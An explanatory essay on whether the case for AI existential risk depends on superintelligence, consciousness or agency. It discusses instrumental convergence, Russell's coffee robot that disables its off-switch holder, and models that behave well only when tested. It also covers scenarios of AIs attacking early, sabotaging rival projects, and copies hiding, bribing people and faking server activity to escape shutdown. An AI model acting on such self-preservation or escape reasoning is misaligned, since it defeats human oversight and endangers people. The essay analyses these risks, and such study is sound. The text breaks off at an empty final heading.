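# Can the case for AI danger do without superintelligence, consciousness or agency?

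## What is the standard argument, and where do the three assumptions enter it?

The best-known argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity concerns a machine far more intelligent than any person. The machine pursues its own goals, gathers power to reach them, and eventually takes control of the future away from people. In films and much public debate, it is also conscious and wants things the way a person does. The argument therefore assumes superintelligence and agency, and the popular version adds consciousness. A case for concern can rest on all three assumptions or on fewer. For instance, criminals can misuse an AI system that has no goals, and a badly designed system can fail without being clever. Judging what a case with fewer assumptions can establish requires first understanding what each assumption contributes to the full argument.

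### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain of thought. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", social skills included. Breadth matters here as much as height. Bostrom rules out companies and the scientific community, which do things no individual can do but are not intellects, and which do many other things worse than one person. (The US administration's 2026 use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI is a different matter.)

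Consciousness means subjective experience: there is something it is like to be the system. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would have any.

Agency means choosing actions by how well they serve a goal, with plans that span several steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses nearly the same notion for his "agentic planners", which make and execute plans to pursue objectives, based on a model of the world. Agency comes in degrees, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, break it into four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They then profile several systems, from the Go-playing program AlphaGo to a version of the chatbot Claude that can use software tools.

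Desire causes the most confusion, because the word has two senses. It can mean a felt wish, which only a conscious being can have, or a stable tendency to bring something about, with or without any feeling. Philosophers also use this second sense for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that dispositions to act are its only essential feature. On this theory, Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea tend to accompany the desire but aren't essential to it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account that defines desire by its role in producing action together with belief.

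These properties do not always occur together. The chess engine AlphaZero plays better than any human, and it has agency on the board because it plans ahead towards a win. Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner. But it is not a superintelligence, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Few people doubt that a dog feels hunger and pain, but it is unclear how much it plans. A thermostat has a stable tendency to keep a room at 20 degrees, which is about the least that anyone could call a desire, but it is not an agent because it has no model of the house and makes no plan.

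A coding agent is harder to classify, and matters more in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) describes how such "language agents" work. A user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model develops a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. Such a system has agency, and it acts on real computer systems instead of a game board. Its goal comes from the user, and the description leaves open whether it feels anything.

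### The argument in six premises

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the core of the standard argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review it under the name "the Problem of Power-Seeking". Carlsmith gives a stricter version and attaches a probability to each step. In outline it runs as follows:

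1. People build and deploy AI that is far more capable than humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. The AI is goal-directed: it plans and acts in order to bring something about.
3. Its goals are wrong, in that they differ from what its developers or users intended.
4. It seeks power over people, because power helps it reach those goals.
5. It succeeds.
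6. The result is permanent.

The first premise raises the question of why anyone would deploy such a system, and Bales and colleagues offer several reasons. Some people will not take the danger seriously, competition between companies and between governments rewards speed over care, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only in use. On the second premise, developers may deliberately build systems that pursue goals, because systems that do so competently can carry out complex tasks. Goal pursuit may also emerge in training without anyone intending it. The engineer Eric Drexler disagrees, and argues that advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and preferable.

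The third premise relies on the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. If the thesis is right, high intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so on its own it gives no reason to expect bad goals.

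Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine able to threaten humanity would need to be able to reflect on its own goals, and that such a machine might not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales and colleagues reply that human beings with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

The positive reason to expect AI to have the wrong goals is the way developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a task, receives a score, and changes to score higher. The score may not capture what the developers wanted. One team rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Even with a well-chosen score, a system can learn a goal that fails in new surroundings. Another system learned to collect shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting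 them where there were no monsters.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that such errors happen but doubts that they become as large as the argument requires. For example, an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused on moral grounds. That is fair evidence that language models do not interpret instructions in an absurdly literal way. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, since a system can explain what is wrong with a plan and still act on other goals.

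### Why power?

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Bostrom lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Giving an agent a modest goal may not stop it from pursuing these aims. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

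A system cannot act on a reason it does not recognise. AlphaGo, for example, models only the Go board, so it cannot represent its own shutdown, let alone resist it. Carlsmith therefore adds a condition he calls strategic awareness. The system must be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that knowledge in its plans.

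Thorstad finds a gap later in the argument. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it. Money would serve most people's goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. The argument also requires that agents pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the informal case nor the leading mathematical theorems establish this.

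Tarsney defends part of the premise. He models an agent as maximising expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Because the agent's goals are unknown, he draws its utility function at random, giving each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1 without favouring any outcome in advance. An aim is convergent, roughly, if an agent with such random goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent in this sense under several definitions. But Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every option an agent might face, so in many situations the result gives no prediction. It is more predictive when the agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

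Neither result shows how closely real systems resemble the model. Training, human intentions and technical limits shape a real AI's goals, and Bales and colleagues accept that what matters is whether power serves those goals, whether or not they are typical. Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect strategically aware agents to tend somewhat to protect themselves and acquire power. To conclude that such an agent would sacrifice humanity for power, we need a separate argument about how badly its goals have gone wrong.

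### Where each assumption does its work

| Premise | Superintelligence | Agency | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI | Yes in the classic version; weaker versions ask for less | No | No |
| 2. Goal-directed | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Wrong goals | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Seeks power | Strengthens the premise | Yes | No |
| 5. Succeeds | One route of several | Yes, unless people hand power over | No |
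| 6. Permanent | Strengthens the premise | Yes, in the usual explanation | No |

The last column lists no conditions because the argument concerns what a system does. Bales and colleagues say explicitly that it does not assume AI will become conscious or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Bostrom was wary of Omohundro's phrase "AI drives" because it suggests the kind of urge people feel. He remarks that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent aim in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. The second premise does involve desire, but only in the sense of a stable tendency to bring something about.

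Superintelligence enters the argument in the first premise, but dropping it also weakens the fourth and fifth. It is one reason the AI would win, though Bales and colleagues give two others. Software is easy to copy, so many merely capable systems might seize power by cooperating, and people might give power away, as when a military hands control of its drones to AI. Carlsmith accordingly requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power. But if Tarsney is right, power-seeking is predictable because of the prospect of near-total power, which a system of modest ability seldom has. Bostrom himself allows that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to expand or that have rivals of similar strength.

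The argument also relies on agency in its last step, the claim that the damage would last. The main reason to think so is that a strategically aware agent would work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith observes, it is not trying to avoid being cleaned up.

### Three conclusions

People who argue about AI danger often defend different conclusions. The mildest is that AI does serious harm, which is already true, since self-driving cars have killed pedestrians. A stronger claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale from which humanity could recover. Carlsmith's fourth premise sets a threshold of this sort, at more than $1 trillion of damage from unintended power-seeking. The strongest claim is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic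 loss of humanity's prospects. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" to cover both globally devastating harm and threats to human existence, so a reader can easily take support for one as support for the other.

Much of the dispute is about which premises are needed for which conclusion. Serious harm from AI requires none of the six. If only the first four hold, an AI might seek power and fail, but still cause a catastrophe in the attempt. The last two premises are needed to make the catastrophe existential. Other arguments for existential catastrophe try to do without the middle premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI with goals opposed to human interests. Typically, only the second assumes AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.

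Carlsmith explains why the shorter path might not lead to existential catastrophe. An AI system that does not seek power can do a great deal of damage, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist being stopped. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain such a problem before it became existential. His point covers unintended behaviour by AI but is weaker for misuse, because the people behind the system may fight very hard to keep it running.

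Which assumptions each party makes depends roughly on the conclusion it wants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, assumes both superintelligence and goal-directedness. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Carlsmith assumes agency but requires less than superintelligence. Advocates of "responsible development" would rather set the whole scenario aside, and some of them call it a diversion from misinformation and lost jobs, harms that require none of the three assumptions. There is also a tactical motive for dropping the assumptions, since a case without them gives a sceptic less to reject. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209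 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts. Superintelligence is a forecast, and so, for the most part, is an AI with dangerous goals of its own.

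## Does AI have to be conscious, or want anything, to be dangerous?

In October 2014 the philosopher of mind John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Searle argued that people had no reason to fear that superintelligent computers would rise up and kill them, because computers are not conscious and so have no motives. In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun also dismissed the idea of a machine takeover, in a Scientific American article called *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their objection was different from Searle's. He denied that a computer can have a felt wish, while they denied that an AI would have one particular tendency, the drive to dominate.

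Searle's objection and Zador and LeCun's need different answers. If engineers built a conscious machine from scratch, Searle's objection would no longer apply to it, but Zador and LeCun's would, since they ask why even a "sentient AI" would want to take over the world. If programs without consciousness copied themselves and competed for computers to run on, evolution might give them a drive to survive. That would answer Zador and LeCun's objection but not Searle's.

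### Searle's argument

Searle distinguishes facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as the existence of mountains and molecules, from facts that depend on people's attitudes, such as those about money and marriage. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he puts a machine's computation in the second group. The circuits are real, but what they do counts as information or calculation only because conscious people treat it that way.

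He also distinguishes simulation from duplication. A computer model of a heart can help engineers design artificial hearts, but it doesn't pump blood. An artificial heart does, so it duplicates what matters about the real one. Searle thinks that computers only simulate thought, and that a machine with real beliefs and desires would have to duplicate the brain's power to produce consciousness. He accepts that someone may eventually build such a machine.

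Searle thinks a computer's lack of consciousness doesn't matter when it flies a plane or wins at chess, because those tasks need only the right behaviour. But he argues that anyone who worries about a malicious superintelligence needs the malice to be real, and that it can't be real without consciousness. Hibbard (2014) quotes and rejects this argument in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle accepts that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight, and rules out only that computers would set out to do so from motives of their own.

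The standard argument for AI danger does not assume that computers would bear anyone ill will, which they could not do if desires require consciousness and computers lack it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* calls the fear of machines turning evil a red herring and compares humanity to ants whose hill is in a valley that people flood for a hydroelectric dam. The ants drown because the people are good at getting what they want, even though they don't hate ants.

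### Goals without feelings

Searle could answer that the dam builders at least want electricity, while a computer wants nothing. The physicist Max Tegmark's example of a heat-seeking missile, which the institute's page uses, addresses that objection. The missile detects an aircraft's heat and keeps steering towards it. The simplest explanation of its path is that it has the goal of hitting the aircraft, and a pilot who thinks of it that way will predict its turns correctly. It makes no difference to the pilot whether the missile feels a sense of purpose.

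Even if Searle is right that the missile has a goal only because observers attribute one to it, the steering and explosion that kill the pilot do not depend on anyone's attitude. Searle's example of the heart also counts against him here. A simulated heart cannot help a patient because it pumps no blood. But a program that plans a break-in to a computer network and sends the commands has broken into the network, whether or not its planning was real thought.

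The missile example doesn't explain how a machine could do harm that nobody asked for. Engineers designed the missile to destroy aircraft, and Searle had already allowed for machines that people program to kill. Tegmark has since used the example for another purpose, comparing pulling the plug on a superintelligence to trying to unplug a missile in flight, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). That comparison doesn't explain such harm either.

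Stuart Russell gave that explanation in a public exchange about Zador and LeCun's article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a robot in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance affects the results, and the agent collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

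Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero. The harm follows from an innocent goal and the situation in which the robot pursues it. Russell gave the robot no hatred, no survival instinct and no instruction to harm anyone.

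A takeover would also seem to require some self-awareness, since a machine that hides its plans has to know what it is and notice when people are watching. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this ability *situational awareness* and defines it entirely by behaviour. A system has it to the extent that it can report facts about itself, recognise its circumstances and act accordingly. In one test, researchers tell a model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that replies in German has used a fact about itself, whether or not it experienced anything. The same is true of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) similarly distinguishes functional consciousness, which should grow with a system's intelligence and matters for safety, from phenomenal consciousness, which is the felt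 kind.

These replies are enough to answer Searle. A machine can pursue a goal, harm people along the way and conceal what it is doing, all without feeling any desire. Russell makes the point more generally with a thought experiment. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy humanity. Learning whether the program would be conscious would give you no reason to change that prediction.

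### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured instincts for survival and reproduction. Intelligence does not seem to require a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. People tend to assume that the two go together because intelligence helped individual primates gain rank. Since AI systems did not evolve, they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

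Much of this fits the standard argument, since Bostrom also holds that intelligence does not determine goals. Zador and LeCun deny that a harmless goal would lead a machine to fight people for control. The missile example does not answer them, because they agree that machines can have goals. Nor does the behavioural definition of situational awareness, because they never said that a machine must feel something to be dangerous. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists "AI can't be conscious" and "drives have to be programmed in" as separate objections. He dismisses the second because research indicates that such drives do appear, for game-theoretic and economic reasons. That is too quick, because the dispute is about how far that research applies to real systems.

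Russell's robot does bear on their claim. It has no interest in rank, yet it disables a person. LeCun and Zador replied that nobody sensible would build it:

- LeCun said that designers would include safeguards in the robot's objective and a way to add more when problems came to light. Leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes.
- He added that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that a second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.
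- Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

Most of these replies change a number in the calculation. Suppose pressing the button lowers the robot's expected reward by *c*, because of a penalty in its objective or the risk of retaliation. The robot then presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. Russell's mathematics is correct, and LeCun and Zador are betting that designers will make *c* large enough in every situation that matters. The force field is a different kind of reply, and a poor one because, as Russell pointed out, a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

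LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he thought showed that people can change a bad objective once they see its effects. Russell replied that the example supported his own view, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The moderator, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, thought the disagreement might partly be about how much risk to accept, and that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing such errors while Russell would not.

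The coffee robot example shows that a drive to resist people can arise without evolution or a programmer putting it there. It does not show that such drives are common or strong. That would require instrumental convergence to hold across many goals and in systems that people actually build, and Thorstad's doubt about how far agents would take it applies fully here. Grey and Segerie describe a hide-and-seek game that provides modest evidence for instrumental convergence. Researchers rewarded AI agents only for hiding or for finding each other, yet the hiders learned to seize blocks and lock them in place as barriers. The agents sought control of resources because it helped them win, but they did so in a small simulated world where nothing discouraged it.

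AI could also acquire a survival drive through natural selection, which does not depend on instrumental convergence. Zador and LeCun rely on AI never having gone through natural selection, but that could change. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a warning from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that if developers fail to program the first very capable systems correctly, natural selection will favour those that put their own survival first. He did not expect them to hate people. Grey and Segerie describe how this might happen if AI systems could copy themselves onto new computers and earn money to pay for them. The copies that were best at avoiding detection would spread at the expense of the rest. The argument requires systems that already replicate outside human control, so it better explains how a loss of control could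 get worse than how one would start.

### Would consciousness itself change the risk?

The replies to Searle show that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious. Whether consciousness would make it more dangerous is a separate question. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions and imagines a magic wand that makes an existing AI conscious and changes nothing else. He says the result would be a conscious being with the intelligence of a cockroach or perhaps a mouse, which is no threat to humanity. That comparison badly underrates present systems, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The wand doesn't change the AI's abilities or goals, so it doesn't change how dangerous the AI is. If some present systems are already conscious, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton believes, then consciousness alone has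 not led to extinction.

VanRullen then considers how consciousness could affect the risk indirectly. It might lower the risk by making empathy possible, since a system presumably has to be able to feel in order to share another being's pain. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has called computers without this capacity "sociopaths", and at least two companies have said they want to create artificial consciousness partly to make AI safer. But humans are conscious and capable of empathy, and they built nuclear weapons. VanRullen accepts this objection and claims only that empathy *could* help.

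Consciousness might also accompany higher risk if some advanced abilities are impossible without it, a hypothesis VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy". Companies racing to build more capable AI would then end up building conscious AI, whether they meant to or not, though the danger would still come from the abilities. Searle could have used this hypothesis to make a better argument than the one he made. If superintelligence requires consciousness, and no computer can be conscious, then no computer will be superintelligent. But that argument needs evidence that particular abilities depend on conscious experience, and it would not rule out danger from less capable systems.

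A conscious AI might also have grievances. VanRullen describes a case in which a conscious, otherwise harmless system turns on people because they treated it as a mindless tool. Unlike in Russell's example, felt desire contributes to the danger here, but the suffering would be dangerous only if the system could plan and act on it.

### When people believe that an AI is conscious

Beliefs about AI consciousness can change the risk from AI even if they are false. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) says that people who fail to recognise a conscious AI may torture it, while people who mistake an unconscious AI for a conscious one may compromise human safety for its sake. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists human disempowerment as one of four major risks related to conscious AI and recommends against deliberately building such AI.

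The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks takes this furthest in *Suicidal Compassion*, a September 2026 opinion essay in AI Frontiers. He criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and could exist in far greater numbers, total utilitarianism would favour giving them nearly everything. Philosophers call such a being a *utility monster*. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which AIs of this kind receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive the rest.

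Hendrycks worries about what an AI developer might do if voters decided to keep humans in charge permanently. A developer who thought this would deprive future AIs of immense happiness might release a system able to overrule the voters, and accept some risk that humanity would die out. Hendrycks does not say that people at AI companies are plotting extinction. His evidence that developers with this view have influence is largely the personal and professional ties between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The essay also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. That is one person's estimate, and Hendrycks reports no case in which a company put AI welfare ahead of human survival.

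People can care about AI welfare without wanting to hand the future over to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and they want the race to superintelligence to stop. Some may also want to hand the future over for reasons unrelated to AI consciousness. Critch estimates that another 5% or so of AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

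Hoel (2026), a neuroscientist, points out in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that an AI with utilitarian values that believed itself conscious could decide by itself that killing all humans was morally correct. If its developers had meant to give it those values, the AI would count as successfully aligned. Hoel therefore proposes "qualiaphobic" networks, which engineers would design so that theories of consciousness apply to them as little as possible. One way is to make the network more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and does almost nothing in between. An AI that knew it was built like this would have good reason to think that it was not conscious and that its own welfare did not count.

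Hoel also expects such systems to be easier to control. They would have no selfish moral reason to refuse a shutdown, and people would have fewer scruples about retiring old models, resetting their memories or putting them through hostile tests. The point about people is stronger. LeCun's reassurances assumed that someone would be willing to switch a machine off or rewrite its objective, but a person who thinks that this kills or harms a feeling being may hesitate when the need is most urgent. The point about the AI is weaker, because Russell's robot resists being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee, not to protect its own welfare. Proof that it feels nothing would remove one justification for resisting but leave *p* and *c* unchanged. Hoel acknowledges that deception, misuse and resistance for the sake of some greater good would remain possible.

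Encouraging people to doubt that AI is conscious is harmful if the doubt is mistaken. As VanRullen notes, people who are too attached to a chatbot need to hear that it only seems conscious, while people who mistreat a conscious system need to hear that it really is, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether a system is conscious.

### What researchers and the public believe

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The questions were about subjective experience, defined to include both perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Each respondent gave either probabilities for fixed dates or dates for fixed probabilities. The table shows the median answers for fixed dates and some of the opinions.

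| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that some AI had experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Agree that AI with experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 46% | 59% |
| Disagree | 25% | 14% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build it | 17% | 41% |

Averages for 2024 were much higher than the medians, about 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, so a minority already thought AI experience fairly likely. Individual experts differ just as widely. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that conscious AI would exist within a decade, and that Hinton said in 2025 that it already existed.

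The views about danger are harder to interpret. Many respondents may be thinking of films in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. Some may instead take experience as a sign of ability, since most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge. No majority of researchers thought experience was necessary for any of the abilities in the survey, which suggests that few of them accept conscious supremacy.

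The survey also gives some idea of how many people might hesitate to switch off an AI. The median respondent among both the public and researchers wanted to be about two-thirds confident that an AI had experience before giving it any moral consideration. Median forecasts for 2034 are well below that. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked about an AI that respondents were confident had experience, 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported "computing rights", which include a right to energy, and that is close to a right not to be switched off.

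None of the premises of the standard argument require AI to be conscious, so the argument doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness, which nobody has. If AI isn't conscious, the argument can't appeal to malice or resentment, or to the possibility that an AI might hold back out of sympathy. But an AI that isn't conscious can still be dangerous because people wrongly believe it is. Removing desire, in the sense of a stable tendency, would weaken the argument far more. Russell's robot, for example, would have no reason to press the button if it had no tendency to fetch coffee.

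## Does AI have to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe?

The standard argument for AI danger relies on superintelligence. If an AI is far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, the argument goes, we can predict that it would defeat us without explaining how, just as we can predict that a person will lose to Stockfish, the top chess program, without predicting a single move. MIRI describes how Stockfish relentlessly pursues a win and changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way, and expects a superintelligence to treat the physical world as Stockfish treats the board.

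MIRI suggests how large the gap could be. As a lower bound, it imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and so do almost 200 years of thinking every week. It accepts that they would have to wait for experiments, but expects them to get by with few tests, as engineers do when they design space probes. It compares a war against this nation to an 11th-century army fighting a modern one.

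None of this follows for a system that is about as capable as a person, or superhuman at only a few things, because such a system might lose to people. Without superintelligence, anyone making the case for danger has to name a method of attack, show how the AI would get the access and resources to use it, and explain why people would fail to stop it. A sceptic then has more claims to dispute, but they are claims that both sides can check.

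### A few dangerous skills

People fear a superintelligence because it would have the skills needed to take over the world. The researcher Kaj Sotala argues that an AI with only those skills would be just as dangerous, even if it was hopeless at everything else. Sotala calls them *crucial capabilities* and concentrates on three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Critics of superintelligence often point out that intelligence is not a single quantity on which a machine could score higher than a human. This doesn't weaken Sotala's argument, because an AI could be able to design a pathogen without being good at unrelated tasks.

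None of these skills becomes dangerous at a fixed level. The harm from a biological attack depends on how fast the world can detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine, so the same AI could be a grave threat in one decade and a manageable one in the next. Sometimes access can make up for a lack of ability. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear arsenal, and so could an AI in the same position.

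In the usual story, the AI gets its access by escaping from developers who are trying to contain it. Sotala adds several reasons people might let it out. A company might do so to keep up with competitors, a terrorist to cause destruction, and an idealist because the AI seems to deserve freedom. Others might trust it too much, or be so close to death that they will try anything. An AI formally limited to giving advice could also run a company in practice, if its advice had never been wrong and managers feared losing their jobs for ignoring it.

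Sotala also asks how much harm an AI with these skills could do. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to completely dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. Sotala adds a lower level, the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human wellbeing across the world and kill ten million people or more. An AI with a major strategic advantage could do this much harm and still fail to take over the world.

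Competition from other AIs can make it sensible for an AI to attack before it is sure to win. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of defeating humanity now and would have a 60% chance in a year. If it waits, there is a 95% chance that another AI will act first and shut it out, so its overall chance of winning is 60% of 5%, or 3%. It does better to attack now, even though it has a 95% chance of failing. It might also attack for something much less than world domination, such as independence from its developers.

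Two of Sotala's scenarios show how each kind of advantage might lead to catastrophe. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that have the wrong goals but are not enormously capable. Each AI concludes that a stronger one may soon appear, so it attacks early despite poor odds. Several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google begins to follow the advice of a strategy AI, grows more powerful, and starts to take questionable actions that increase its power further. By then nobody can stop the company. Code that the AI wrote, and that few people can understand, quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

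The first scenario requires less than the second, only several misaligned systems with one dangerous skill each, and people regain control at the end. The second ends in a decisive advantage without superintelligence, but only if courts, governments and rival companies all fail for years and nobody exposes the sabotage. Sotala presents both as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are.

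### Strength in numbers

An AI with no superhuman skills might still defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would want to, and asks the reader to suppose that for some strange reason people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. His argument therefore addresses only the fifth premise of the standard argument, that the AI succeeds.

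Karnofsky imagines a single system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing power to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each.

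That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that took a year to train the system could run about 300 million copies. Hardware that did it in three months would be four times as fast and could run over a billion. The number also depends on how much computing power the training needed. If training took only 10^28 operations, and each copy still took the same computing power to run, there would be enough to run about 3 million copies for a year. Karnofsky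 assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, and noted that a later date would make his numbers larger. An earlier date probably makes them smaller. Three million tireless experts would be a formidable force, but they would not outnumber the people defending against them.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent figure of 50 million in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He imagines a country of that many people appearing somewhere in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He therefore assumes much of the superintelligence that Karnofsky did without.

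Being numerous helps the AIs only if they cooperate. Many companies and governments will have AI, but Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among their systems is no protection if the systems share goals that humans do not and are willing to join forces. That is a large assumption. Rival companies each want money for themselves, and their competition still leaves most people with something to eat. AIs with different goals might block one another in a similar way. Copies of one model are more likely to cooperate than rival companies are, because they can share a single goal. If that goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, it is met equally well whichever copy makes them. Cooperation against humans is therefore most plausible where a few models do most of the work.

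People could also switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might bribe, threaten or trick people into renting servers for them, or fake their activity so that a company believes its servers are busy earning money. They could then build up this base until governments were as hesitant to attack it as they are to attack many small countries today. Running only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because there would be spare computing power everywhere, which the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder. A single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself and start to earn money.

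Human criminals and rebels already do most of these things on a smaller scale, so no step requires a superhuman mind. The hard part is doing them together, because millions of copies would have to keep the same secret while people used, inspected and retrained them. Karnofsky accepts that people would catch some AIs stealing or lying, but doubts that scattered incidents would make the world give up a profitable technology.

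### A real swarm

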